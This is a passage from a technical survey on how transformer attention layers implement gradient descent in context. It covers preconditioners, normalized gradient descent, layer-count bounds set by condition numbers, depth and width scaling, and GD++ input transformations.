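The effect of $k$ is easiest to see on the two-example prompt from the first section, with $\hat\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and $w_\star=(1,2)$. No repeated scalar step can solve this prompt exactly. Now use the preconditioner with $a=0.8$ and $k=0.6$, which rotates a vector by about 37 degrees without changing its length. At $w_0=(0,0)$ the gradient is $-(2,1)$, so the first pass moves to

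$$w_1=(0.8\cdot2+0.6\cdot1,\ -0.6\cdot2+0.8\cdot1)=(2.2,\,-0.4).$$

The gradient there is $(2.4,\,-1.2)$. The preconditioner turns it into $(1.2,\,-2.4)$, and subtracting this gives the exact answer, $w_2=(1,2)$. Applying the same matrix twice therefore achieves what two unequal scalar steps could.

This works because the first pass moves error from one eigenvector to the other, which a scalar step cannot do. When $A$ has a skew part, the factors $I-A\hat\Sigma$ no longer reduce to a polynomial in $\hat\Sigma$, so the residual polynomial doesn't describe the loop.

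The example again fits the weights to a single prompt, and the gain is much smaller when one matrix must work for all prompts. For $d=L=2$ and 20 examples, solving Ott's equations gives $a\approx0.83$ and $k\approx0.10$, a turn of about seven degrees. With these values, the loss is only 0.3% lower than with the best multiple of the identity. Two separate layers with unequal scalar steps would lower it by 31%.

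For much longer prompts, expanding the loss in powers of $1/n$ gives $k\approx1/\sqrt n$ and a reduction of about 4%. The skew part therefore vanishes in the limit, as it must for $A$ to approach the identity. Ott's theorem shows that Gatmiry and colleagues' description of the minimizer is incomplete for finite prompts, but it doesn't contradict the limit they proved.

For larger models, Ott uses numerical minimization. The threshold number of examples at which the skew part appears rises with dimension and falls with the number of loops. In six dimensions, the threshold is 39 with two loops and 15 with four. With ten loops, it equals $d+4$ for the dimensions he tested. With $d=5$ and $L=6$, the skew part jumps from nearly zero to about 0.4 at ten examples, so it is not always as small as in the two-dimensional case. The symmetric part grows at the same point, which suggests that turning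 makes larger steps useful. His fitted formula gives a threshold of about 18 examples for $d=10$ and $L=5$.

A single number no longer describes such a step. The movement $K\nabla R$ is always perpendicular to the gradient, so to first order only the symmetric part lowers the loss on the prompt. Averaging the diagonal of $A$, a common way to measure step size, gives only $a$ and leaves out the turn. In two dimensions, the step has two parameters, an angle and a length of $\sqrt{a^2+k^2}$ relative to the gradient. In higher dimensions, the turn can differ from plane to plane.

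Training may also fail to find this solution. Ott's calculation shows that in two dimensions, with 15 or more examples, the best multiple of the identity is a saddle point. Rotating or reflecting the inputs doesn't change the average loss, so the gradient at any multiple of the identity is also a multiple of the identity. Gradient flow that starts at such a matrix therefore never develops a skew part, just as layers that start equal stay equal. A random starting matrix or a finite batch would break the symmetry.

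Ott also gives reasons to doubt that the effect extends beyond this model. In preliminary checks, it disappeared when he removed the restriction that most weight blocks stay zero. He also compared BERT, a language model with separate layers, with ALBERT, a variant that shares weights across layers, and found no significant difference in the skew part of their attention weights. The result is best understood as applying to optimal repeated gradient steps, since there is no sign so far that trained language models use it.

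### When the same weights give a growing step

In the models above, the same weights imply the same preconditioner in every pass. Softmax attention changes this, as Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, show for classification. Their labels are $y_i=\pm1$, and the model has to recover the direction of the vector $w_\star$ that separates the two classes. The loss on the prompt is

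$$R(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i},$$

which becomes small when $w$ puts every example firmly on its correct side.

The model stores its current $w$ in the last column, next to columns containing the vectors $z_i=y_ix_i$. A layer compares $w$ with every $z_i$, with a negative sign, and the softmax turns the scores into the weights

$$s_i=\frac{e^{-w\cdot z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-w\cdot z_j}} .$$

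Examples that $w$ classifies badly get the largest weights. The layer then adds $\alpha\sum_i s_iz_i$ to $w$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number in the value weights. The numerators in this sum add up to $-n\nabla R(w)$, and the denominator is $nR(w)$. Each pass is therefore exactly

$$w\ \leftarrow\ w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla R(w)}{R(w)} .$$

This is normalized gradient descent, although many textbooks divide by the length of the gradient instead of the loss.

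The effective step size, the factor that multiplies the plain gradient, is $\alpha/R(w)$, so it changes from pass to pass even though $\alpha$ doesn't. At $w=0$, the loss is 1 and the effective step size is $\alpha$. Once the loss has fallen to 0.01, the effective step size is $100\alpha$.

For example, in one dimension, if every $z_i$ equals 1, then $R(w)=e^{-w}$. With $\alpha=1$, the normalized step adds 1 to $w$ in every pass, which gives $w=10$ after ten passes. Plain gradient descent with step size 1 reaches only about 2.5, because its gradient shrinks along with the loss. To move from $w=9$ to $w=10$ in the tenth pass, as the normalized step does, it would need a step size of $e^9$, about 8,100.

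A looped softmax model can thus have a step-size schedule that varies over its passes and adapts to the prompt, with only a single number in its weights. Chebyshev steps for regression, by contrast, need a different fixed number in each layer of a stack. The looped model's adaptation scales all directions by the same factor, so it does not act as a preconditioner.

Normalization also speeds up convergence. Zhang and Cao combine their construction with known results on normalized gradient descent to show that the direction of $w$ approaches the maximum-margin solution, whose separating boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. The error after $L$ passes is at most of order $\log n/(\alpha L)$. For plain gradient descent, they give a rate of $\log\log L/\log L$, so a model that implemented it would need exponentially more passes to reach the same accuracy.

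They also prove that training can find such a layer. They train one layer to imitate a single plain gradient step of size $\alpha_0$ from a random unit vector, using Gaussian inputs with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. When the weights start at zero, the training problem reduces to two scalars, one in the value weights and one that scales the attention scores. If $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, the value scalar converges to approximately $\alpha_0e^{\sigma^2/2}$ and the score scalar to approximately 1.

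The factor $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ comes from averaging $e^{-w\cdot z_i}$. In high dimension, a random unit vector is nearly perpendicular to $w_\star$, so the products $w\cdot z_i$ are approximately Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, which gives an average of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. A normalized step is divided by the loss, so it has to be larger by this factor to compensate. With $\sigma=1$, the predicted learned values are about 0.82 for a teacher with step size 0.5 and 1.65 for a teacher with step size 1. The scalars in the experiments ended close to these predictions.

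The architecture can explain the mismatch between teacher and student. Within the family of weights that training can reach here, any positive values of the two scalars give normalized gradient descent, possibly on rescaled inputs. The layer cannot express the teacher's plain step for all prompts, so training finds the scale at which a normalized step best approximates it. Zhang and Cao make the stronger suggestion that the mismatch is a sign that transformers may discover algorithms other than the one used to supervise them.

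To test a loop trained as a whole, Zhang and Cao applied one shared layer 5, 10 or 20 times and trained it on the error in the final direction, with 60 examples in 20 dimensions and a random input covariance. More passes gave a lower loss and faster training. The learned matrices of the 20-pass model had the block structure of the construction. The training signal didn't specify the intermediate steps, so this is better evidence for unaided learning than the one-layer theorem, but it comes without a convergence proof. They display the learned matrices only for 20 passes, so the experiment doesn't show whether training with more loops leads to a smaller $\alpha$.

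## How many gradient steps does a task need, and when does more depth stop helping?

In linear attention, a layer that takes one plain gradient step removes only part of the error. The number of such layers a prompt needs depends on how unequal the eigenvalues of its covariance are. It also depends on the training prompts, because training can build the inverse covariance into the weights, and the model can then finish in far fewer steps than the condition number suggests.

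### Layer counts from the condition number

Suppose the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$ can lie anywhere between $m$ and $M$, with $\kappa=M/m$, and the error in every direction must fall to a share $\varepsilon$ of its initial value. Solving the earlier formulas for the largest remaining error gives the number of layers, rounded up:

$$L_{\text{equal}}=\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln\frac{\kappa+1}{\kappa-1}}\approx\frac{\kappa}{2}\ln\frac1\varepsilon,\qquad L_{\text{Chebyshev}}=\frac{\operatorname{arccosh}(1/\varepsilon)}{\ln\frac{\sqrt\kappa+1}{\sqrt\kappa-1}}\approx\frac{\sqrt\kappa}{2}\ln\frac2\varepsilon .$$

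For a thousandfold reduction in error, the counts are:

| Condition number | Layers, best equal steps | Layers, Chebyshev steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 12 |
| 100 | 346 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 121 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 381 |

Agarwal and colleagues give the same scaling, with $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for equal steps and $\sqrt\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for Chebyshev steps. Gatmiry and colleagues' estimate of order $\kappa$ layers therefore applies to a constant step size. The accuracy target matters much less than $\kappa$. At $\kappa=100$, each further factor of ten in accuracy takes about 115 equal steps or 11 to 12 Chebyshev steps. The target in the table is the distance from $w_\star$. A thousandfold reduction in squared error needs only 173 equal steps or 21 Chebyshev steps.

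The Chebyshev schedule needs 38 layers instead of 346, and its steps also add up to less, about $380/M$ compared with about $685/M$ for the equal steps. Agarwal and colleagues show that its average step is below $\sqrt\kappa/M$, which is $10/M$ here, while the best constant step is about $2/M$. But its largest step is about $96/M$, and it multiplies the error at the top of the range by about $-95$ until other layers cancel it.

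By the earlier root-counting argument, no choice of $L$ scalar step sizes can improve on these worst-case counts. With 37 layers at $\kappa=100$, at least 0.12% of the error always remains at some eigenvalue in the range. Momentum has the same limit, because any fixed method that combines the gradients from $L$ steps multiplies the error by a polynomial of degree at most $L$ that equals 1 at zero. A model can need fewer than order $\sqrt\kappa$ layers only if its layers do more than take gradient steps, for example by transforming the inputs.

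The limit assumes that the weights encode only the range of the eigenvalues. If every prompt had the same five eigenvalues, five steps would be enough at any $\kappa$.

The worst case also overstates the prediction error. On a long prompt, the squared error on a new query weights each direction by its eigenvalue, so the directions that converge most slowly matter least. This error is at most $\|w_\star\|^2$ times the largest value of $\lambda\,p(\lambda)^2$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and $M$. That value is about $M/\big(e(2L+1)\big)$ for $L$ equal steps of size $1/M$, and $M/(2L+1)^2$ for the best unequal steps. Neither expression depends on the condition number. Agarwal and colleagues note that accelerated methods have rates of order $1/L^2$ when the smallest eigenvalue is zero. With eight layers, the bounds are 2.2% of $M\|w_\star\|^2$ for equal steps and 0.35% for the best unequal steps.

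### Isotropic inputs: depth makes up for short prompts

Bordelon and colleagues work out how much depth helps for three kinds of training prompts. In the first, the inputs are isotropic. In the second, they have a fixed covariance. In the third, the covariance keeps its eigenvalues but is randomly rotated in each prompt. They analyze the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow at a fixed ratio.

For isotropic inputs, gradient flow that starts at zero keeps the shared matrix a multiple of the identity, so training a looped model of any depth amounts to tuning one number. Without label noise, the final loss is that of $L$ gradient steps at the best constant step size,

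$$\mathcal L=\min_\eta\int(1-\eta\lambda)^{2L}\,d\mu(\lambda),$$

where $\mu$ is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution for the given $n/d$. In their simulations with $d=32$, the trained models' losses follow this formula closely.

With one layer, this is the quadratic from the first section in the limit of large dimension, $1-2\eta+\eta^2(1+d/n)$. The best step is $\eta=n/(n+d)$, which leaves

$$\mathcal L_{L=1}=\frac{d}{n+d}=\frac{1}{1+n/d}.$$

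Bordelon and colleagues give a different value, $(1+n/d)^{-2}$, probably from their separate calculation for a single layer trained with stochastic gradient descent. That calculation takes the squared distance between the learned matrix and the identity as the loss, which is $(1-\eta)^2=(1+n/d)^{-2}$ at the best step size. This is the error the trained layer would leave on an infinitely long prompt, where $\hat\Sigma$ equals the identity. The error is larger on prompts of the training length. At $n=d$, it is one half, compared with one quarter on an infinitely long prompt.

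At the other extreme, with unlimited layers, the loss tends to $1-n/d$ if there are fewer examples than dimensions and to zero otherwise. When $n<d$, the examples span only $n$ directions, and no number of gradient steps can recover the part of $w_\star$ outside them. For depths in between, the best constant step found earlier, $1/(1+d/n)$, gives these losses:

| Examples per dimension | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | Unlimited layers |
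|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.593 | 0.541 | 0.513 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.273 | 0.196 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.185 | 0.083 | 0.027 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.016 | 0.0008 | 0.000004 | 0 |

Depth helps most when $n$ is close to $d$, which is also where Bordelon and colleagues see the largest gains. At $n=d$, the loss falls slowly, as $1/\sqrt L$, so many more layers can still reduce it. On shorter prompts, most of the loss comes from directions missing from the examples. On longer prompts, a single layer already does well and a few more leave almost nothing to improve, while with unlimited examples additional layers don't help at all.

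Label noise reduces the value of depth further. With noise variance equal to $c$ times the signal variance, the best step for one layer becomes

$$\eta=\frac{n}{n+(1+c)d},$$

and the loss, measured against noise-free answers, becomes $(1+c)/(n/d+1+c)$. For $n=d$ and $c=1$, the step falls from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac13$, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.667. Two layers at their best step sizes, about 0.27 each, reach 0.636. If the hidden vector is Gaussian, no method of any kind can get below 0.618 on average, which is the loss of ridge regression with the right penalty. Everything beyond the first layer can therefore lower the loss by at most 0.049, compared with 0.5 when the labels are exact.

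### One fixed covariance: the weights do the work in advance

When every prompt has the same covariance $\Sigma$, one layer is enough for unlimited noiseless prompts, however unequal the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are. Bordelon and colleagues show that the preconditioner $A=\Sigma^{-1}$ brings the loss to zero at any depth in this setting. In their experiments, deeper models did not overtake shallow ones even after very long training.

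On finite prompts, the same preconditioner reduces the problem to the isotropic one in the coordinates $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$, so the condition number of the original task drops out. What remains is the random variation of a covariance estimated from $n$ examples, whose condition number in high dimension is

$$\left(\frac{1+\sqrt{d/n}}{1-\sqrt{d/n}}\right)^2\qquad\text{for } n>d.$$

A thousandfold reduction of the worst error in these coordinates then takes the following numbers of layers, for any $\Sigma$:

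| Examples per dimension | Condition number left | Layers, equal steps | Layers, Chebyshev steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 | 118 | 22 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 13 | 7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |

Plain gradient descent needed 346 equal steps on a task with $\kappa=100$. Only 13 steps are needed with the inverse covariance in the weights and ten examples per dimension.

Longer training offsets part of this saving. Let $\omega_k$ be the variance of the hidden vector along the eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. If the hidden vector's covariance has the same eigenvectors as $\Sigma$, each eigenvalue $a_k$ of a one-layer model's preconditioner grows at the rate $\omega_k\lambda_k^2(1-\lambda_k a_k)$ on unlimited prompts. The error in that direction shrinks like $e^{-\omega_k\lambda_k^3t}$ over training time $t$. With equal $\omega_k$ and $\kappa=100$, gradient flow takes a million times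 as long to fit the smallest direction as the largest. An optimizer that rescales its updates, such as Adam, could reduce this difference. Extra layers don't speed up training, because the error in each direction falls exponentially in $t$ with one layer but only as a power of $t$ in the limit of many layers.

The learned inverse also fits only the covariance of the training prompts, so the low layer count doesn't carry over to prompts with a different covariance.

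### Rotating covariances: the prompt has to supply the directions

A random rotation in each prompt removes this shortcut, because no fixed matrix can be close to $\Sigma^{-1}$ for every prompt. Bordelon and colleagues prove that gradient flow from zero again keeps the matrix a multiple of the identity, so the trained model performs plain gradient descent. More depth then lowers the loss even with unlimited examples.

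Suppose every prompt has unlimited examples and a covariance with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, as in the earlier two-example prompt, and $w_\star$ points in a random direction. If the eigenvectors are the same in every prompt, one preconditioned layer solves the task. If they rotate between prompts, the best single step size is 0.52, which leaves 11% of the initial squared prediction error. Two equal steps of 0.64 leave 4.8%. Steps of 0.5 and 2, which solved the earlier prompt, leave no error here either, because rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues. The number of layers a task needs thus depends on the covariance's condition number and on which of its properties stay constant across prompts.

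*Multi-layer Cross-Attention is Provably Optimal for* (2026) finds a similar advantage for depth on a different task. Its prompts combine several kinds of data, such as images and text, linked by hidden factors. The input distribution can vary with the task, whereas earlier theory usually assumed it was fixed across tasks. A single layer of linear self-attention cannot reach the best possible prediction on this data. A multi-layer model with linearized self-attention and cross-attention, which passes information between the kinds of data, can reach it, and gradient flow converges to that solution under certain restrictions on the parameters. This supports the idea that variation between prompts creates a need for depth, but it doesn't confirm any step count because the deeper model also has a different architecture.

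### How depth trades off against width

Real data rarely have just two distinct eigenvalues. For the rotating setting, Bordelon and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues, in decreasing order, follow a power law, with $\lambda_k$ proportional to $k^{-\nu}$. The part of the signal beyond the first $k$ directions is proportional to $k^{-\nu\beta}$. A large $\nu$ means that the variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next, and a large $\beta$ means that the high-variance directions contain most of the signal.

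With unlimited context and exact labels, the loss after $L$ equal steps is

$$\mathcal L=\sum_k\lambda_k\omega_k(1-\eta\lambda_k)^{2L}.$$

The largest eigenvalue limits the step size to less than $2/\lambda_1$, and Bordelon and colleagues take $1/\lambda_1$ as the approximate optimum. After $L$ such steps, the model has fitted the directions with eigenvalues well above $\lambda_1/L$, which are roughly the first $L^{1/\nu}$. The remaining signal is of order $L^{-\beta}$, so the loss falls at that rate. The exact best step moves from $1/\lambda_1$ towards $2/\lambda_1$ as the number of layers grows, but this affects only the constant. Halving the loss takes twice as many layers if $\beta=1$ and four times as many if $\beta=\tfrac12$.

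By the counts at the start of this section, a power law with $\nu=1$ in 1,000 dimensions, which has $\kappa=1{,}000$, would need thousands of equal steps to reduce every error a thousandfold. The average loss, however, starts falling with the first few layers, because they fit the directions that contribute most to it. Each added layer then helps steadily less, and improvement doesn't stop abruptly at any depth.

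Other resources can limit the loss as well. Bordelon and colleagues model width by giving the transformer $N$ features instead of all $d$ inputs, through a fixed projection. With $t$ again for training time, they arrive at

$$\mathcal L\approx c_t\,t^{-\beta/(2+\beta)}+c_N\,N^{-\nu\beta}+c_L\,L^{-\beta}+c_n\,n^{-\nu\beta}.$$

The sum is an approximation, and each exponent comes from making three of the four resources unlimited and measuring how the loss depends on the fourth. The separate terms for width and depth mean that neither can fully replace the other. In the paper's simulations, widening the model at fixed depth eventually stopped lowering the loss, as did deepening it at fixed width, but increasing both together kept lowering it.

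They count compute as $t\,n^2N^2L$, and for a fixed budget the best shape has $L$ proportional to $N^\nu$, which keeps the width and depth terms in balance. A model of width $N$ can fit roughly the first $N$ directions, whose eigenvalues span a factor of $N^\nu$. This factor is the condition number of the part of the data that the model can represent, so the best depth is proportional to that condition number, which is the scaling for equal steps. With $\nu=1$, a model twice as wide should also be twice as deep, and with $\nu=2$ it should be four times as deep.

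If we balance all four terms and take $\nu=\beta=1$, halving the loss requires doubling the width, the depth and the number of examples, and multiplying the training time by eight. Compute then grows by a factor of $8\cdot4\cdot4\cdot2=256$.

These figures assume equal steps, which are only a saddle point for a stack that can learn unequal ones. A rough calculation, which Bordelon and colleagues do not report, suggests that unequal steps can keep the residual polynomial small down to eigenvalues of order $\lambda_1/L^2$ instead of $\lambda_1/L$. The loss could then fall at least as fast as $L^{-2\beta}$, and the balanced depth would grow no faster than $N^{\nu/2}$. The isotropic case with $n=d$ fits this pattern because the bottom of its spectrum corresponds to $\beta=\tfrac12$, which gives the earlier rates of $1/\sqrt L$ for equal steps and $1/L$ for unequal ones. The predicted shape of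 the best model therefore depends on whether training leaves the saddle, and fitting a looped model cannot show whether it does.

### What carries over to softmax attention

The scaling law above comes from a model in which training changes a single matrix per layer. A real attention layer multiplies several matrices together, which changes how fast it learns. Bordelon and colleagues analyse linear attention with separate key, query, value and input weights. They start these weights at small values and fix the length of the weights that read in the answers and read out the prediction. In the balanced solution, all the trainable scales grow together, and the step size is proportional to their fifth power. The exponent for training time changes from $\beta/(2+\beta)$ to $5\beta/(5\beta+2)$, or from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac57$ when $\beta=1$. In the example above, halving the loss would take 2.6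 times as much training instead of eight. The depth term remains $L^{-\beta}$, which suggests that the benefit of depth doesn't depend on this detail of the parameterization. Their simulations of this model closely follow the predicted curves.

Bordelon and colleagues also found that greater depth lowered the loss in their softmax models, which had separate layers and were closer to ordinary practice. They trained these models with Adam, multiplied each layer's contribution by $1/L$, and set the learning rate using CompleteP, a scaling rule that keeps it constant as depth changes.

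The benefit of depth therefore doesn't depend on linear attention, tied weights or gradient flow. The explanation for it is less certain, because most accounts of transformers would predict better performance at greater depth, which makes that result weak evidence for the theory. A stronger test would train softmax models of several depths on very long prompts, once with a fixed covariance and once with rotating ones. If the linear theory applies, greater depth should give almost no gain with the fixed covariance but still improve performance with rotating ones.

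## Can one layer do the work of more than one gradient step?

Each layer counts as one gradient step only if it leaves the input vectors unchanged. Such layers change only the $y$ row of the prompt, so they all use the same covariance $\hat\Sigma$. A general linear attention layer can also change the $x$ rows. The next layer then fits the remaining residuals to different inputs, and the two layers together can achieve more than any two gradient steps.

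### How GD++ changes the inputs

In the hand-built gradient step, a zero block in the value weights $P$ keeps the $x$ rows fixed. GD++ puts the matrix $(\gamma/\eta)I$ in that block. The layer then makes two changes at once, both computed from the columns it receives:

$$x_j\leftarrow(I-\gamma\hat\Sigma)\,x_j,\qquad y_j\leftarrow y_j-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i\cdot x_j .$$

The second change is the usual gradient step. The first multiplies the part of each input along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\gamma\lambda$. For small enough $\gamma$, this shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. The query's $x$ entries change in the same way, and the next layer works with the eigenvalue

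$$\lambda'=\lambda\,(1-\gamma\lambda)^2 .$$

The residuals are still an exact linear function of the new inputs, with a different hidden vector, so the next layer can continue the regression. However, later layers cannot correct the error left in a direction with $\gamma\lambda=1$, because that direction disappears from the inputs.

The two-example prompt from the first section, with eigenvalues 2 and 0.5, shows the benefit. With $\gamma=\tfrac27$, the inputs $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ become $(\tfrac67,0)$ and $(0,\tfrac67)$, and the query $(1,1)$ becomes $(\tfrac37,\tfrac67)$. Both eigenvalues become $\tfrac{18}{49}$, so the condition number falls from 4 to 1. If the first layer also takes the earlier step of 0.4, the $y$ row contains 0.4, 1.6 and −1.2, as before. A second step of size $\tfrac{49}{18}$ turns these into 0, 0 and −3, which gives the correct prediction of 3. Any other first step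 would also work, because one step is enough once all eigenvalues are equal. Two plain gradient steps solve this prompt only if their sizes are 0.5 and 2.

A trained layer has to work for a range of eigenvalues, say from $m$ to $M$. The condition number after one layer is smallest for

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{M+\sqrt{Mm}+m}.$$

This choice sends both ends of the range to the same value, while the largest new eigenvalue, $4/(27\gamma)$, comes from a point in between. If $\kappa$ is large, the new condition number is about $4\kappa/27$, so one layer divides it by almost seven. Once $\kappa$ is close to 1, each layer roughly squares its distance from 1. With a starting condition number of 100, and the best constant step for the current range in every layer, the error shrinks as follows:

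| Layer | Condition number of its inputs | Largest share of the error left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98% |
| 2 | 16.7 | 87% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 49% |
| 4 | 1.3 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.02 | 0.06% |

The first three layers hardly reduce the error. They mainly make the problem easier, so counting gradient steps from the loss after each layer would greatly underestimate their contribution.

This recipe needs a different $\gamma$ in each layer, because $\gamma$ has to grow as the inputs shrink to keep the same effect. With one shared $\gamma$, the largest eigenvalue falls only like $1/(2\gamma\ell)$ after $\ell$ passes, so a looped GD++ layer soon stops improving the conditioning.

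Von Oswald and colleagues checked whether trained layers improve the conditioning in this way. They trained models that apply one layer twice on prompts of several lengths, read $\gamma$ from the weights, and measured the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ over 10,000 prompts. The table compares their values of $\gamma$ with those given by the formula above. The eigenvalues are not divided by $n$ here, so $\gamma$ is correspondingly smaller.

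| Examples | Eigenvalue range | $\gamma$ from the formula | Learned $\gamma$ | Condition number before and after, with the learned $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.097 to 7.7 | 0.115 | 0.099 | 80 → 16 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 10.8 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 16 → 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 to 17.2 | 0.037 | 0.029 | 6.0 → 2.1 |

The learned values are 14 to 21% below those the formula gives. This is a good match, given that the formula uses only the two extreme eigenvalues while training minimizes an average over prompts. Too large a $\gamma$ is also riskier than too small a one. For 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues found that condition numbers grow very quickly once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.1, because some prompts then have an eigenvalue close to $1/\gamma$.

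### What the polynomial's degree allows

With fixed inputs, $L$ gradient steps leave a share $p(\lambda)$ of the error, where $p$ has degree $L$. With changing inputs, layer $\ell$ multiplies the error by $1-\eta_\ell\lambda_\ell$, where $\lambda_\ell$ is the eigenvalue that this layer receives. The first layer receives $\lambda$ itself. The second receives $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which has degree 3 in $\lambda$, and each further layer triples the degree again. The residual polynomial is the product of all these factors, so its degree is

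$$1+3+9+\dots+3^{L-1}=\frac{3^L-1}{2},$$

or 1, 4, 13 and 40 for one to four layers.

No linear attention stack can exceed this degree, whatever its weights. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) proves a closely related bound by multiplying all the examples and their answers by a number $s$. Each layer multiplies three activations together, so after $L$ layers every activation is a polynomial in $s$ of degree at most $3^L$. The query's column enters only once in each product, which lowers the maximum degree for that column to $3^L-1$. The column contains only even powers of $s$ because the examples enter in pairs. Since $\hat\Sigma$ grows with $s^2$, the degree in $\lambda$ is at most $(3^L-1)/2$.

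A high degree permits fast convergence but doesn't guarantee it. Two GD++ layers give a polynomial of degree 4 but have only three adjustable parameters, because the last layer's $\gamma$ is applied too late to affect the prediction. The four roots therefore can't all be set independently. The first layer's step size sets one root freely, but the other three must satisfy $\sqrt{r_3}=\sqrt{r_1}+\sqrt{r_2}$, where $r_3$ is the largest of the three. Three layers give a polynomial of degree 13 but have only five adjustable parameters.

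The restriction can be mild. For eigenvalues between 1 and 9, two layers with steps of 0.152 and 1.19 and $\gamma=0.148$ leave at most 0.147 of the error. Two Chebyshev steps leave up to 0.47, three leave 0.25 and four leave 0.12, so the two layers reduce the error almost as much as four Chebyshev steps. The first step removes nearly all the error around $\lambda=6.6$, and the input change then nearly deletes the inputs around $\lambda=6.8$, where little error remains. The improvement therefore doesn't come from narrowing the spectrum. With $\gamma=0.2$, the polynomial would have the same degree, but the inputs along $\lambda=5$ would vanish after one layer. A first step of 0.152 would leave 24% of the error in that direction, and no later layer could reduce it.

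The degree also gives a minimum number of layers. At a condition number of 100, reducing the error a thousandfold takes a polynomial of degree at least 38. Three linear attention layers reach only 13, so four is the minimum. The table sets this minimum and the GD++ recipe beside the earlier counts for plain steps:

| Condition number | Plain steps, equal | Plain steps, Chebyshev | GD++ recipe above | Minimum for any linear attention |
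|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 346 | 38 | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 3,454 | 121 | 7 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 34,539 | 381 | 8 | 7 |

The recipe uses only one or two more layers than the minimum.

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that, with suitable values of $\eta$ and $\gamma$, GD++ reaches a relative error $\varepsilon$ in order $\log\kappa+\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$ layers. The first term is for the layers that reduce the condition number $\kappa$, and the second is for the layers after that, when each layer reduces the error by a larger factor than the last. Methods with this second term are usually second-order, meaning they use the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. GD++ obtains the curvature by multiplying the inputs by their covariance.

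### The depth needed for diverse prompts

Gatmiry and colleagues ask how deep a model must be to handle every prompt whose eigenvalues lie between $m$ and $M$. The labels contain no noise, and the weights may depend on the range but not on the individual prompt. This differs from their earlier analysis of looped models, where all prompts came from one distribution. Their answer depends on what a layer may change:

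| What layers may change | Lower bound on depth | Enough for a stack | Enough for a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the $y$ row | order $\sqrt\kappa$ | order $\sqrt\kappa\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | order $\kappa\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Everything | order $\log\kappa$ | order $\log\kappa$ at fixed accuracy | order $\log\kappa$, plus eight further layers |

Both lower bounds also hold when a ReLU replaces the softmax. The upper bound for a stack with fixed inputs uses Chebyshev steps. For unrestricted layers, Gatmiry and colleagues rely on an existing construction of Newton's method. This construction, described below, uses ReLU attention and small feed-forward networks. GD++ achieves the same order with linear attention alone.

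The orders of magnitude are right, but some constants are wrong. Theorem 1 sets the threshold for restricted layers at $\sqrt\kappa$ layers and the relative error at one half. The proof, which rescales a single prompt, supports $\sqrt\kappa/6$ layers and an error of one quarter. Rescaling cannot yield the theorem's stronger constants in general. For example, if the covariance is a multiple of the identity, $\sqrt\kappa$ Chebyshev steps leave only about 27% of the error.

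The table leaves a gap between $\sqrt\kappa$ and $\kappa$ for restricted loops, but a short argument closes it. On prompts with covariance $\lambda I$, $L$ passes with a shared matrix $A$ leave the error $(I-\lambda A)^L$. For any eigenvalue $a$ of $A$, even a complex one, $|1-\lambda a|$ is at least $(\kappa-1)/(\kappa+1)$ for some $\lambda$ in the range. A restricted loop therefore needs order $\kappa$ passes, so sharing weights increases the number of passes needed when the inputs stay fixed.

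Layers can share weights even when they change the inputs. The Newton construction keeps the original inputs next to the transformed ones, so the same weights work in every pass, whereas GD++ overwrites its inputs and needs new weights each time.

Gatmiry and colleagues also trained restricted linear attention on ten-dimensional prompts with 20 examples. Each prompt's covariance was a multiple of the identity, with the multiple drawn uniformly between 1 and $\kappa$. Models needed more layers as $\kappa$ rose from 2 to 4 to 8, and loops did about as well as stacks of the same depth. This confirms the theory's prediction that the required depth grows with $\kappa$, but the values tested are too close together to show whether it scales with $\sqrt\kappa$ or $\kappa$.

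### Why a stack can fail outside its training data

Letting each layer use different weights has a drawback. Gatmiry and colleagues construct a training distribution with $L$ covariance matrices, one for each layer of a restricted stack. The first $L-1$ have eigenvalues between $m$ and $2m$, and the last is $MI$. Layer $\ell$ uses the inverse of the $\ell$-th covariance as its preconditioner, which removes the entire error on prompts with that covariance. The training loss is zero, so this stack is a global minimizer.

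On other prompts, the same layers can greatly increase the error. Suppose a five-layer stack has learned the eigenvalues 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 and 10, and a prompt has the eigenvalue 9. The first four layers multiply the error by −6.5, −5.4, −4.6 and −4, and the last multiplies it by 0.1. The final error is about 65 times the initial one, although 9 lies well inside the range of the training data.

In general, if a share $\epsilon$ of the test prompts has eigenvalues between $8m$ and $(1-\delta)M$, the test loss is at least $\epsilon\,\delta^2 d\,9^{L-1}$. The theorem states this bound with $\delta$, but its proof gives $\delta^2$. Each of the first $L-1$ layers at least triples the error, so the squared error grows by a factor of at least 9 per layer.

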